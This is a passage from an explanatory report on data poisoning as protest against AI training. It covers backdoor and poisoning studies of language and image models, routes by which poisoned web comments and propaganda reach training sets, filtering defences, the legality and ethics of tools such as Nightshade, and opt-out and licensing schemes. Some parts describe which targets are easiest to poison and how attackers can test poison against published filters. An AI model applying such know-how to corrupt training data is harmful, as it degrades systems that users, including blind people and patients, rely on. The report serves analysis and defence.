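Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage directly. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed

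Q(r) = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · rᵃ

where r is the poison's share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. To measure this kind of damage, the team used larger shares of poison than studies of backdoors do.

The formula depends on the poison's share of the training data, so a developer can reduce the damage by adding clean data. Dilution did not help against the 250-document backdoor. Halder and colleagues proved that if a model responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, the exponent *a* would normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The value they measured was not a whole number. Their explanation, which involves rare but informative examples in the data, allows *a* to be below 2, in which case small amounts of poison would do more harm than the smooth theory implies. Both *a* and the constant *C* were higher in larger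 models. A higher *C* means more damage, but a higher *a* makes the damage shrink faster as the share falls.

Suppose each of the 46,000 followers of the Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI posted 100 texts of 500 tokens, for a total of 2.3 billion tokens. If 4% of the texts reached a hypothetical training dataset of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.0009% of it. That is close to the lowest share that Graf and colleagues tested, which shifted a single preference in a small base model when every text pushed the same way. The same amount of text spread over thousands of unrelated jokes would probably have no measurable effect.

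Crowds are no more likely to damage image models as a whole. When the Nightshade team trained its small model from scratch, the model collapsed when roughly 5% of the training data was poisoned. In a dataset of 600 million pictures, 5% is 30 million, and if a filter caught 99.98% of the poisoned pictures, a crowd would have to post 150 billion to get that many through. Ruining an entire frontier model is the least realistic goal a crowd could pursue.

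### From a web page into training data

The 4% in the Reddit calculation is based on an estimate by Graf and colleagues for comments under web pages. They looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Then they swapped poisoned comments into saved copies of pages and ran these through the kind of software that developers use to extract and filter text. The probability that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is

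0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The factors are the chances that the page has comments, that the text extractor keeps the poisoned comment, and that the page passes the filters. For a comment already on a page, only the last two apply, which gives about 4%.

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, getting 250 poisoned pages into a dataset takes about 190,000 attempts; the team's range is 100,000 to a million. Software that posts comments automatically could make that many. But the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not have the same effect. The estimate also relies on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

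Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison, the type used in the 250-document experiment, but preserved about two-thirds of false claims about companies and products.

Propagandists have already tested part of this route on the real web. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, searched the Common Crawl archive for articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda, probably to influence language models. It found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each Common Crawl release contains roughly 2 billion items, so 40,000 articles are equal to only about 0.002% of one release.

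Pages in Common Crawl's archive don't necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab tested the base version of Llama 3.1 by giving it the first sentence of an article and letting it continue. It completed a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce material from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from that operation. The researchers couldn't test most of the Pravda articles because they were newer than the model's training data. Common Crawl had saved many pages from a Chinese network without their text, which appeared only after a browser ran a script.

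DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT article supports this in that propaganda got into a released model, but it doesn't show that the model would repeat the claims in response to an ordinary question. RT's articles may also have appeared on many other sites, an advantage an unknown protester's page wouldn't have.

### Has poisoning harmed a released model?

None of these studies reports that protest poisoning damaged a released model. The Nightshade team poisoned its own copies of image models, and Souly and colleagues trained their own models for the experiment. Graf and colleagues did not post their comments on real websites. DFRLab examined a released model, but the text it found came from a state broadcaster, and the model still worked.

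Nobody has reported a case, but one could have occurred. A company can discard a failed training run without telling anyone, and outsiders can't easily tell whether poisoning or an ordinary fault caused a bad image. Any damage so far has probably been small, because millions of people use the leading models and a large, lasting fault in one of them would be hard to hide. Artists have had Nightshade only since January 2024, so it can't have affected models trained on older data.

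### What developers can do, and what it costs

Developers can begin by checking the data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from web pages or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing snapshots of the same page to spot text added later. For image datasets, *TraceGuard* kept substantially more clean data than some competing filters.

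After training, a developer can check for general damage by measuring how well the model predicts clean text, and for corrupted subjects by prompting it for common ones. A backdoor could pass both tests because they don't include its trigger. Shan and colleagues put the computing cost of the first Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, and a frontier model costs far more. But if the model fails a test, the developer can return to a copy saved during training and lose only the work done since then. Developers can also reduce the risk by buying data directly from its owners, as Nightshade's makers want them to.

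Checking the data is cheap by comparison. If a detector on a rented processor checks 100 pictures a second and the processor costs $2 an hour, checking a billion pictures costs about $5,600. Building and updating the detector probably costs more, because that takes skilled staff.

Higher costs for developers are therefore the most achievable form of damage, but a larger crowd doesn't raise them much. A new poisoning tool can make every careful developer improve its filters, even if few artists use the tool. Once a filter works, catching poisoned pictures from more artists adds almost no cost. Protesters would put more pressure on developers by regularly inventing new kinds of poison than by recruiting more people to use an old one.

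### Who is more exposed

Small developers are more vulnerable to poisoning than the largest companies. DFRLab expects small developers and developers of openly available models to rely more on public archives and to filter less rigorously. Graf and colleagues add that developers who publish their data often publish their sources and filtering software too. An attacker can then test poison against the same filters before posting it. Models for languages with little text online are also easier targets, because there is less clean text to dilute the poison.

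People who fine-tune models use much smaller datasets, so a few poisoned examples can make up a noticeable share. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. It then tried to find the poison with three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most of the set-ups found none. Shan and colleagues name NovelAI, Scenario.gg and Lensa AI as image companies that keep training public models on new data for their own products. If such a company scrapes its new pictures from the web, its situation is much closer to the Nightshade experiments than a frontier developer's. A company that makes or licenses its pictures is much safer.

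Rare subjects are easier to poison in any model. At the 2% rate, poisoning "alien" takes 1,440 pictures, while poisoning "portrait" takes almost 400,000. An artist's own name may be rarer still. If it appears in 500 captions, 2% is just ten pictures, which the artist could supply alone. Shan and colleagues measured the rate on ordinary subjects, so it may not hold for names, and a good filter would still remove the pictures. Even so, an artist trying to stop a base model from learning their name has a much easier task than a crowd trying to break the model.

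## Whether poisoning is lawful and whether it is right

Poison that a filter removes is unlikely to get anyone into legal trouble, because most computer crime laws require damage or an intention to cause it. The law matters more if poisoning works. The EU's AI Act requires developers to take measures against data poisoning, but the legal position of people who poison data is less clear, according to *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), an essay by three Monash University researchers that Stuff republished from The Conversation. Their legal risk depends on whether they cloak their own pictures, publish pictures to damage a model, or serve false pages to crawlers.

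### Cloaking one's own picture

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, allows both criminal charges and lawsuits by victims. One offence is accessing a computer without authorisation, or going beyond authorised access, and obtaining information. Another is knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation.

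A painter who runs Glaze on her own portrait and posts it hasn't accessed anyone's computer and doesn't intend to damage one. She wants to stop a mimic from learning her style, and the mimic's software still works, though the model it produces draws badly. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considers liability unlikely even for people who alter an input so that a finished model misreads it, since a wrong answer doesn't corrupt anything in the system. Glaze differs a little because it affects training, but the mimic chose the pictures and ran the training.

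The painter has a weaker case for cloaking a picture if a client owns it, as Disney owned some of Hollie Mengert's. Cloaking the client's copy without permission could breach the painter's contract.

### Publishing a picture to damage a model

Suppose the painter instead uses Nightshade, hoping to harm any company that trains on her picture. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that a poisoning attack probably breaks the CFAA's rule against damage. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system, which arguably covers a model that has been made to draw cats when people ask for dogs.

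However, they had a different kind of attacker in mind. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, which users taught within a day to make racist remarks. Those users sent their messages straight to Microsoft's system. The painter uploads her picture to a portfolio site, where a crawler later fetches it, and the picture doesn't harm the site.

A prosecutor could reply that she caused the transmission by leaving the file where she expected a crawler to collect it. Courts have read "transmission" broadly. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes one case in which jamming a police radio counted, and another in which a court found damage after a union's supporters swamped a company with calls and emails. But those victims couldn't avoid receiving the signals, whereas a developer decides which pictures to collect.

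The access offence is less of a threat. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), asking whether a technological gate was open or closed. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a user who words a prompt to get past a chatbot's restrictions has gone through a closed gate. Someone might say the same of poison designed to get past a developer's filters. Even then, the offence requires obtaining information from the developer's computers, and the painter obtains none.

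Intent depends partly on what the artist has said in public. An artist who says, as Nightshade's makers do, that she only wants to make unlicensed data more expensive has a better defence than one who boasts of wrecking models. The defence is incomplete because the tool raises costs by threatening to damage models.

The developer also has to prove harm. The usual threshold is $5,000, which a company could probably reach by paying engineers to investigate. Connecting the loss to one artist is much harder. Someone who posted ten of the perhaps 12,500 pictures needed to corrupt "dragon" supplied less than a thousandth of the poison, and the model would have been corrupted without her. If a court split the $600,000 cost of training the first Stable Diffusion evenly among those pictures, her ten would account for about $480.

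A court might instead hold everyone in a joint plan responsible for the whole loss. Poisoners need to agree on a target to have much effect, but the messages in which they agree on it would be good evidence of a shared intention to do damage.

British law is in some ways stricter. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts in relation to a computer by anyone who intends to impair a program or the reliability of data, or who is reckless about doing so. An artist who knew the risk and didn't care might therefore be guilty. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of an email system consents to receiving ordinary messages but not to ones sent to disrupt it. A developer could similarly argue that it consents to its crawler collecting ordinary pictures but not poisoned ones. The artist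 would answer that she sent the developer nothing and that its crawler came to her site uninvited.

EU law requires member states to punish serious interference with data or computer systems when it is intentional and without right. In Germany, section 303a of the criminal code makes it a crime to unlawfully delete, suppress, disable or alter data. That section fits poisoning poorly, because the artist alters only her own file and the developer changes the model by training on it. Section 303b, on computer sabotage, fits better because it covers entering or transmitting data in order to harm someone. But it applies only if the act seriously disrupts data processing that matters a great deal to the victim, and one wrong concept in an image model may not be enough.

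### Contracts and claims for damages

A company can also sue for breach of its terms of use, which *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls AI developers' "main hope for private enforcement" against misuse. These terms typically forbid users to interfere with the service. They bind only people who agreed to them, so an illustrator with her own website and no account at the AI company has broken no contract. Someone who posts poisoned work on a platform that trains its own models on users' posts, as Meta does with Instagram, runs a greater risk of being sued for breach.

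Breaking terms of use used to be riskier under the CFAA. Calo and colleagues describe a court ruling against a man who kept sending automated messages to Facebook users after the company had told him to stop. *Van Buren* makes it harder to treat a breach of contract as a crime, but a person who opens new accounts to get around a ban still takes a bigger risk than one who only ignores the terms of use.

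If there is no contract, the developer might sue the artist for deceit. It would normally have to show that the artist made a false statement and meant the developer to rely on it, and that the developer reasonably did rely on it and suffered a loss as a result. A Nightshade picture of a dog is labelled "dog", which is true. The developer would also struggle to show that it was reasonable to rely on a stranger's picture it took without asking, especially if the artist had asked crawlers to stay away from her site.

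To prove under any of these claims that a picture damaged its model, the developer would have to admit that it had copied the picture and trained on it, and the artist could respond with a copyright claim. This risk may protect individual artists better than any gap in the computer crime laws.

These scholars all argue by analogy. The decisions they cite concern floods of email, a jammed radio and a poker machine with faulty software rather than training data, so nobody can be confident how a court would treat an artist who poisons it.

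### False pages for a campaign

A prosecutor would have more evidence against a website owner who joins a poisoning campaign than against an artist who posts a poisoned picture on a portfolio site. The owner's server picks out crawlers and sends them a page made for them, which makes transmission easier to prove. If the campaign says publicly that it wants to damage AI systems, as Poison Fountain does, that helps to establish intent. An owner who passes on material without reading it could say she didn't know what it contained, but she presumably joined because she knew its purpose.

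She would again argue that the crawler requested the page. No general rule requires website owners to give visitors accurate content, and sites often show bots and people different pages. Damage would also be difficult to prove, because little trap text survives filtering.

Among the techniques protesters have used, code that acts on the crawler's own machine, like Gergely Nagy's script that freezes the Chrome browser, probably carries the clearest criminal risk. The script's effect is immediate, an engineer could demonstrate it in court, and the operator doesn't have to train a model for it to work. Calo and colleagues also mention a case in which an internet provider interfered with customers' file sharing by sending them "reset" signals. The court held that the information didn't have to be malicious for the CFAA to apply.

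Campaigns that invent stories about real people or companies can also run into defamation law, whether or not a model ever learns the stories.

Site owners have some legal claims of their own. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that American law on trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's property, can restrict scraping. These claims usually work only when the scraping harms the site, for example by making it unable to serve other visitors, and they don't apply to a developer who later gets the data from somebody else.

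A company that ignores robots.txt does not necessarily break the law. In December 2025 a New York federal court dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented a protection by disregarding the file. Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, reports that the judge compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". The publisher tried to add allegations about industry practice and about changes to OpenAI's crawler, but the court refused to let it amend the claim (Stein, 2025, *Opinion & Order*). Goldman points out that the decision covers only one part of copyright law, so it remains unclear whether robots.txt matters for trespass or the CFAA.

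### Does the law protect a cloak from removal?

The Ziff Davis claim relied on section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 to protect digital locks. If a cloak counts as one, a mimic who removes it might break the law even if training on the picture is lawful.

Section 1201 covers two kinds of lock. An access control keeps people from reaching a work, while a copy control lets them see or hear it but restricts what they do with it. The law forbids trafficking in tools for defeating either kind, but it bans circumvention itself only for access controls, as Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains. Congress did not ban circumventing copy controls because some copying is fair use, according to Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025).

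An access control must ordinarily require "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" before anyone can reach the work. Glaze requires no such step. Anyone can open a cloaked picture, and a crawler gets the same file as a human visitor, so the gates in Kilovaty's analysis would be open here too. In a case about printer cartridges, an appeals court said that a lock on the back door doesn't control access to a house with no lock on the front.

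Artists can cite two rulings from 2026 in their arguments. In one case, record companies accuse Suno, which makes an AI music generator, of bypassing YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that hides the address of each audio file. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, allowed the claim to go ahead, although anyone can stream the songs for free. He reasoned that a measure can control access even if it lets people in by an authorised route.

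The other ruling concerns SearchGuard, which uses captchas and similar tests to keep bots out of Google's search results. Reddit accuses a scraping company, SerpApi, and the AI search company Perplexity of evading it. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court found it plausible that SearchGuard is an access control even though people can read the same results, and compared it to a door that recognises residents' faces. An artist could argue that a cloak works the same way, because it shows the painting to people but hides its style from models. She could add that removing a cloak "descrambles" the work, a word the statute uses to define circumvention.

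The comparison between a cloak and SearchGuard probably fails. SearchGuard keeps the bot from getting the page, while a cloak lets the bot take the whole picture and interferes with what a model later learns from it. A cloak therefore looks more like a copy control, which the mimic would be free to remove. Even that category fits poorly, because a cloak doesn't stop anyone from copying the file, and copyright doesn't generally protect an artist's style. Both rulings also came early in their cases and decided only that the claims could proceed.

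If a court treated Glaze as a copy control, the artist could sue people who distribute removal tools. The ban covers tools designed primarily for circumvention, so an ordinary upscaler or GPT-4o should be safe, but a purpose-built remover such as LightShed might not be. Its makers would say they built it to reveal a weakness, and the University of Cambridge presented their work as a warning that artists need stronger defences. The exemption for encryption research that Calo and colleagues mention would be little help, since a cloak isn't encryption. Artists might therefore have a claim mainly against the researchers who tell them when a tool doesn't work.

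ShieldFont fits the definition of an access control better than Glaze does, because a reader needs the font to turn the decoy words back into the original text. But Saylor noted that going through the authorised process isn't circumvention, even for someone who lacks permission to use it. A crawler that opens the page in a browser and reads the screen has arguably gone through that process. It is less clear whether extracting the word pairs from the font file would be circumvention. Saylor left open a similar question about YouTube, where the downloading software may have used a key that the site had issued.

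European law gives artists a better argument. The EU's 2001 copyright directive requires legal protection against circumventing copy controls as well as access controls, and its definition includes "encryption, scrambling or other transformation of the work". A cloak transforms the work to restrict a use that the artist hasn't authorised. However, the measure must also be effective. It doesn't have to be unbreakable, but a developer would point out that a free upscaler removes much of a cloak's effect.

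Removal could also deprive a developer of its defence. EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if the copier has lawful access and the owner hasn't reserved the right. In July 2026 a Munich court held that Suno had no lawful access to songs it had taken by circumventing YouTube's cipher, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The judgment isn't final. An artist might argue that its reasoning also applies to removing cloaks, but Suno had to get round the cipher to download the songs, while a mimic already has the cloaked picture before cleaning it.

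Stretching these laws to cover cloaks could also harm people who have nothing to do with AI. According to Authors Alliance, the software site GitHub has warned that a broad reading of circumvention could threaten ad blockers, screen readers and web archives, which also process pages in ways the site owners may not have intended. An artist who wants legal backing would do better to put her portfolio behind a system that blocks bots, since the Reddit ruling directly supports that kind of protection.

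### Self-defence and deterrence

Bick (2024) calls poisoning a "legal self-help technique". Self-help means protecting your rights yourself instead of asking a court, and both law and ordinary morality limit it. For example, a homeowner may build a fence, but American courts have made owners pay damages for injuring burglars with spring guns.

A cloak such as Glaze is much like a fence, because it affects only people who train on the picture and only spoils the imitation they wanted. The main moral objection to Glaze, from Hönig and colleagues, is that it may give artists false confidence, which is a complaint about how well it works.

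Nightshade is harder to defend this way because it can spoil pictures of dogs for everyone who uses the model. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, argues that poisoning answers "an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights of artists and users". But even if training without consent is a wrong, self-defence normally has to be necessary, and an artist can instead withdraw her work, cloak it or ask crawlers to stay away. Each option has a serious drawback. Withdrawing her work loses her clients, and companies can ignore requests. One artist surveyed by Liu and colleagues wrote that companies must be forced to comply by law because "we can't trust their good faith". Yacura (2024) notes in *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* that OpenAI's form for removing pictures applied only to future datasets. These are good reasons to want something stronger than a request, but they don't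 show that damaging a base model protects the artist better than a cloak or a bot blocker would.

Nightshade's makers rely more on deterrence. Ben Zhao told Communications of the ACM that the damage falls on a company that scrapes pictures "despite opt-out lists and other measures". On this view, the company alone is responsible for that damage.

The case for poisoning as a deterrent is strongest when the developer ignored a clear refusal, and weaker when the developer took the pictures from someone else's public dataset and never saw the artist's website. It also depends on poison hurting the companies that artists most object to, but small developers are more exposed. A deterrent that mostly harms people who lack the resources to detect it is unfair, and it gives the largest companies little reason to change.

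Calo and colleagues argue that designers who fail to prepare for people tricking their systems are as irresponsible as those who neglect ordinary security. That shifts some of the blame to developers, including small ones that release models for others to rely on. The poisoner is still partly to blame, just as a burglar is when the lock was weak.

### Deception and people who use the model

An artist who uses Nightshade on a picture of a dog isn't lying, because people still see a dog and the caption is accurate. She hides the alteration from the developer, but she owes no explanation to a company that took her work without speaking to her. Poison Fountain's faulty code is different because it contains false statements in a form that people can read, copy and run.

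The effect on users depends on whether they would notice the error. Someone who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat loses a few seconds. A programmer who gets a minus sign instead of a plus may miss it and build it into software that other people depend on. The Monash researchers, who are sympathetic to poisoning, accept that users trust AI systems too much and that bad outputs could add to the harms protesters want to prevent. In *Data Poisoning as Resistance*, Schoettner (2026) asks students whether poisoning medical data can be justified. That seems hard to justify, since a patient who receives bad advice has taken nothing from an artist and has no way to avoid the risk.

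Defenders can argue that a single artist's poisoning does too little damage to hurt anybody, which is almost certainly true. A campaign that hopes to force companies to change can't rely on the same argument. Wilkowski argues that developers repair smaller faults, so an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some purposes, including the most critical ones. Mistakes in those critical uses also do the most harm.

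Poisoning can disadvantage blind people even if no model learns the poison. ShieldFont and Sans AI interfere with screen readers. Nightshade can do so less obviously, when an artist fills the alt-text with a one-word tag, such as "dog", instead of a description of the painting. An artist can avoid this by putting the tag in a visible caption and keeping a full description in the alt-text. There is no such easy fix for poisoned models. Blind people use AI to describe pictures and are the users least able to notice a wrong description.

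### Open protest, secret poison and insiders

The Monash researchers compare poisoning to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. But Parks broke the rule openly and was arrested for it, while the salt worked only if guests didn't know about it, and the guests were the ones who tasted it.

The researchers cite the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system", though by definition an illegal one, so using a lawful cloak doesn't qualify. Rawls also required the act to be public and nonviolent, to appeal to the community's sense of justice, and normally to come after legal means had failed. He expected those who broke the law to be willing to accept the consequences. The artists who filled ArtStation with "no AI" signs probably broke no law, but they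 protested openly, which anonymous organisers who supply hidden errors do not. The organisers' campaign is closer to sabotage, which people have sometimes defended in extreme circumstances but which needs a stronger justification than civil disobedience.

Disclosing the poison also affects who gets hurt. A site could announce that some of its pictures are poisoned without saying which ones. A developer that reads the notice can skip the site, which is what most artists want, and one that ignores it knowingly takes a risk. The notice would make a claim of deceit harder to win, though it would also be evidence that the owner acted knowingly. If someone copies a picture into a public dataset without the notice, developers who use that dataset may not know about the poison.

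A company can give such notice more easily than a freelancer. Shan and colleagues say that several companies in creative industries have discussed using Nightshade on their own work. A film studio with lawyers and licensing staff has other ways to defend its rights, so it has a weaker claim to be acting out of necessity.

Employees of AI companies, who may include some of Poison Fountain's organisers, have duties that outside artists don't. A worker who slips bad data into a training set breaks an employment contract and betrays colleagues who trust the data. The worker also faces far more legal risk than an artist, because the CFAA's damage offence applies to insiders as well as outsiders, and the case wouldn't depend on whether a crawler came uninvited. An engineer who uses confidential knowledge of the company's filters to help an outside campaign may also face a claim for revealing trade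 secrets.

Insiders may also know about dangers that the public doesn't. That is a reason to tell someone who can check the facts, and some people would say it gives insiders a stronger duty to act, but secret sabotage hides both the danger and the damage. An employee can object, refuse the work, resign or speak publicly, all of which put pressure on the company without giving its customers a faulty product.

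## Opt-outs, licences and payment compared with poisoning

Creators can also openly refuse to let developers train on their work, or license it for a fee. Neither approach damages a model, but both depend on developers cooperating or courts forcing them to.

### Opting out one picture at a time

An opt-out states, in a registry or in machine-readable code, that nobody may use a work for training. In 2022 the start-up Spawning opened Have I Been Trained, a site where artists could search LAION-5B for their pictures and add them to a Do Not Train registry. By March 2023 it had opt-outs for 80 million works, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). Only about 40,000 of these came from the site's users. The rest came through large rights holders such as Shutterstock and platforms such as ArtStation, some of which excluded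 pictures by default, as The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* explains. Even with these, the registry covered about 1.4% of LAION-5B.

Stability AI promised to leave these works out of Stable Diffusion 3. No American law required it to, and artists can't verify such a promise without seeing the training data.

Even a willing developer has trouble matching refusals to pictures. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* points out that the LAION-5B dataset doesn't record who owns a picture or which web page it appeared on. If an illustrator opts out her own website, the request doesn't cover copies on a client's site. She can instead write the refusal into the picture file, so that copies carry it too. But X and Pinterest remove such labels, according to Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All*, and she would have to upload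 all her older pictures again. Spawning also developed Kudurru, which detects scraping and can withhold the picture, so it doesn't rely on requests alone.

Meta's opt-out, which helped drive artists to Cara, has a different legal basis. Meta let people in the EU object because European data protection law gives them some control over how companies use their personal data. An objection covers a user's own posts but not copies that fans and clients post, and users can't see whether Meta acted on it.

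### Silence as permission in Europe

EU copyright law gives some opt-outs legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining, but it doesn't cover works whose owners have reserved that right. For work published online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

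If an illustrator does nothing, developers can therefore rely on the exception. The law firm Revera writes in *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* that most content carries no reservation in the required format, so in practice training on it is presumed lawful.

Creators who want to reserve their rights have too many ways to do it. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, counts at least ten mechanisms in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, and its guidelines recommend thirteen techniques. The signals can contradict one another. For example, a site's robots.txt might admit a crawler while a label inside the picture forbids training, which gives the developer an excuse to follow whichever suits it. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) reviewed the competing systems while the European Commission was consulting on them.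 The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the web's technical standards, was still revising its draft of a common vocabulary in April 2026.

Very little is known about how well developers comply once they have the files, because breaches are hard to find. A server log doesn't show what a crawler's operator did with the pictures, and a developer who got them from somebody else's dataset never appears in the log. The training data summary that the AI Act requires developers to publish describes broad sources rather than individual pictures.

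The EU's highest court is considering these rules for the first time in a case that a Hungarian news publisher brought against Google. One of the court's advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and it may help illustrators less than publishers because an image generator rarely repeats a whole picture.

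Britain considered a similar system and shelved it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, respondents to the government's consultation said that individuals and small businesses couldn't opt out on every platform and for every copy of their work.

### A price for each visit

In July 2025, Cloudflare began a trial of pay per crawl, which lets site owners charge crawlers a set price per request. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with the price and a rarely used web status code, 402 "Payment Required". If the crawler's operator accepts the price, the crawler repeats the request, and Cloudflare delivers the page and collects the money for the owner.

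Charging companies for each picture they fetch would earn an illustrator very little. If she charged one cent and ten companies each fetched all 200 pictures in her portfolio, she would get $20. Yet one cent is more than 20,000 times the cost per page of the billion-page hobby crawl of 2025, so companies would probably pay it only for pictures they particularly wanted.

A group of publishers and web companies launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL) in September 2025. It adds licensing terms to robots.txt, which otherwise only allows or refuses crawlers. An owner can ask for credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl, or a fee each time a model uses the work in an answer. A non-profit, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for its members, much as collecting societies do for songwriters. Membership gives small creators some bargaining power they wouldn't have alone. But no large AI developer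 had agreed to pay when RSL launched, and a crawler can ignore the terms unless a service such as Cloudflare blocks it.

### What licences have paid

Some companies with large catalogues have licensed them to AI developers. Shutterstock earned $104 million this way in 2023, and pays contributors through a fund. Even if it had paid out the whole sum, divided equally among its more than 700 million pictures, contributors would have received about 15 cents per picture. An illustrator with 200 pictures would have received about $30.

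In music, Universal settled its lawsuit against the generator Udio in October 2025 and licensed recordings for a new service. Warner made deals with Udio and Suno the following month. Both labels said their artists could choose whether to take part. Neither published the sums involved, so outsiders cannot work out what a musician earns from the deals.

A licence can make training lawful without doing much for the people who made the work. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, warns in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision in the Google case could push Europe towards a licensing economy that leaves unresolved whether creators consent and how the money is divided.

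### Pirated books and scraped pictures

The price of a licence depends partly on what a developer would risk in court without one. In June 2025 two California judges held that training language models on books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. One of the judges warned, however, that training without permission would often be illegal, because the model's output could flood the market for the originals. European law has no general fair use defence and relies on specific exceptions (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

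The other judge separated the training from the way Anthropic had obtained some of the books. The company had stored more than 7 million pirated copies, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026), and fair use did not excuse that. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave its final approval in July 2026. The settlement covered about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each before legal fees, and many authors have to share the money with their publishers. At 15 cents a picture, an illustrator would need 20,000 pictures to earn $3,000.

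Illustrators couldn't easily get the same result. Anthropic paid because of how it got the books, whereas most illustrators put their work on public websites themselves. The settlement also covered only books with a registered US copyright, and few illustrators register every piece.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research tool on material from its rival Westlaw (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon.

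Getty Images, the photo library, sued Stability AI in Britain over training on its pictures. It dropped this main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place there, according to Tobitt's *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (2025). In November 2025 the High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures, though it found Stability liable for some outputs that infringed trademarks. Getty's appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" was due in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even if Getty wins, the court won't decide whether training in Britain would be lawful. Getty is also suing Stability in the United States.

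Disney, Universal and Warner Bros., which are suing the image company Midjourney, have got further than most in finding out what data a developer used. A September 2026 order requires Midjourney to give their lawyers and experts a complete copy of the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its image model and for its video model. The copy must include captions, and a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the two sides will split the transfer and storage costs. Midjourney is still trying to have one claim thrown out, that it contributed to other people's infringement.

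Few individuals could pay for such a search. In August 2026 a judge dismissed a 3D artist's proposed class action against Meta but let the artist amend the complaint (Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*). Developers also benefit from delay. EVOX, which owns about 104,000 car photographs, is suing Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt, who argue that training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late and that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026)). An illustrator who sued over copying from 2022 would face all three arguments, and the one about the "look" would be stronger if her complaint was about style.

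### Tracing a picture back to an artist

Fees based on use, such as RSL's fee per answer, require someone to identify whose work a model has used. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (August 2026), Dai and Gifford reported that this is often impossible for image generators trained on a lot of data.

The two MIT researchers asked how a generated picture would change if the model had never seen a particular artist's work. They measured the largest such change:

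CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, y′ᵢ)

Here y is the generated picture, and y′ᵢ is the picture the model produces from the same prompt and starting noise when artist i's work is left out. The distance d measures how much the two pictures differ. A small counterfactual radius (CR) means that leaving out any one artist makes little difference to the picture.

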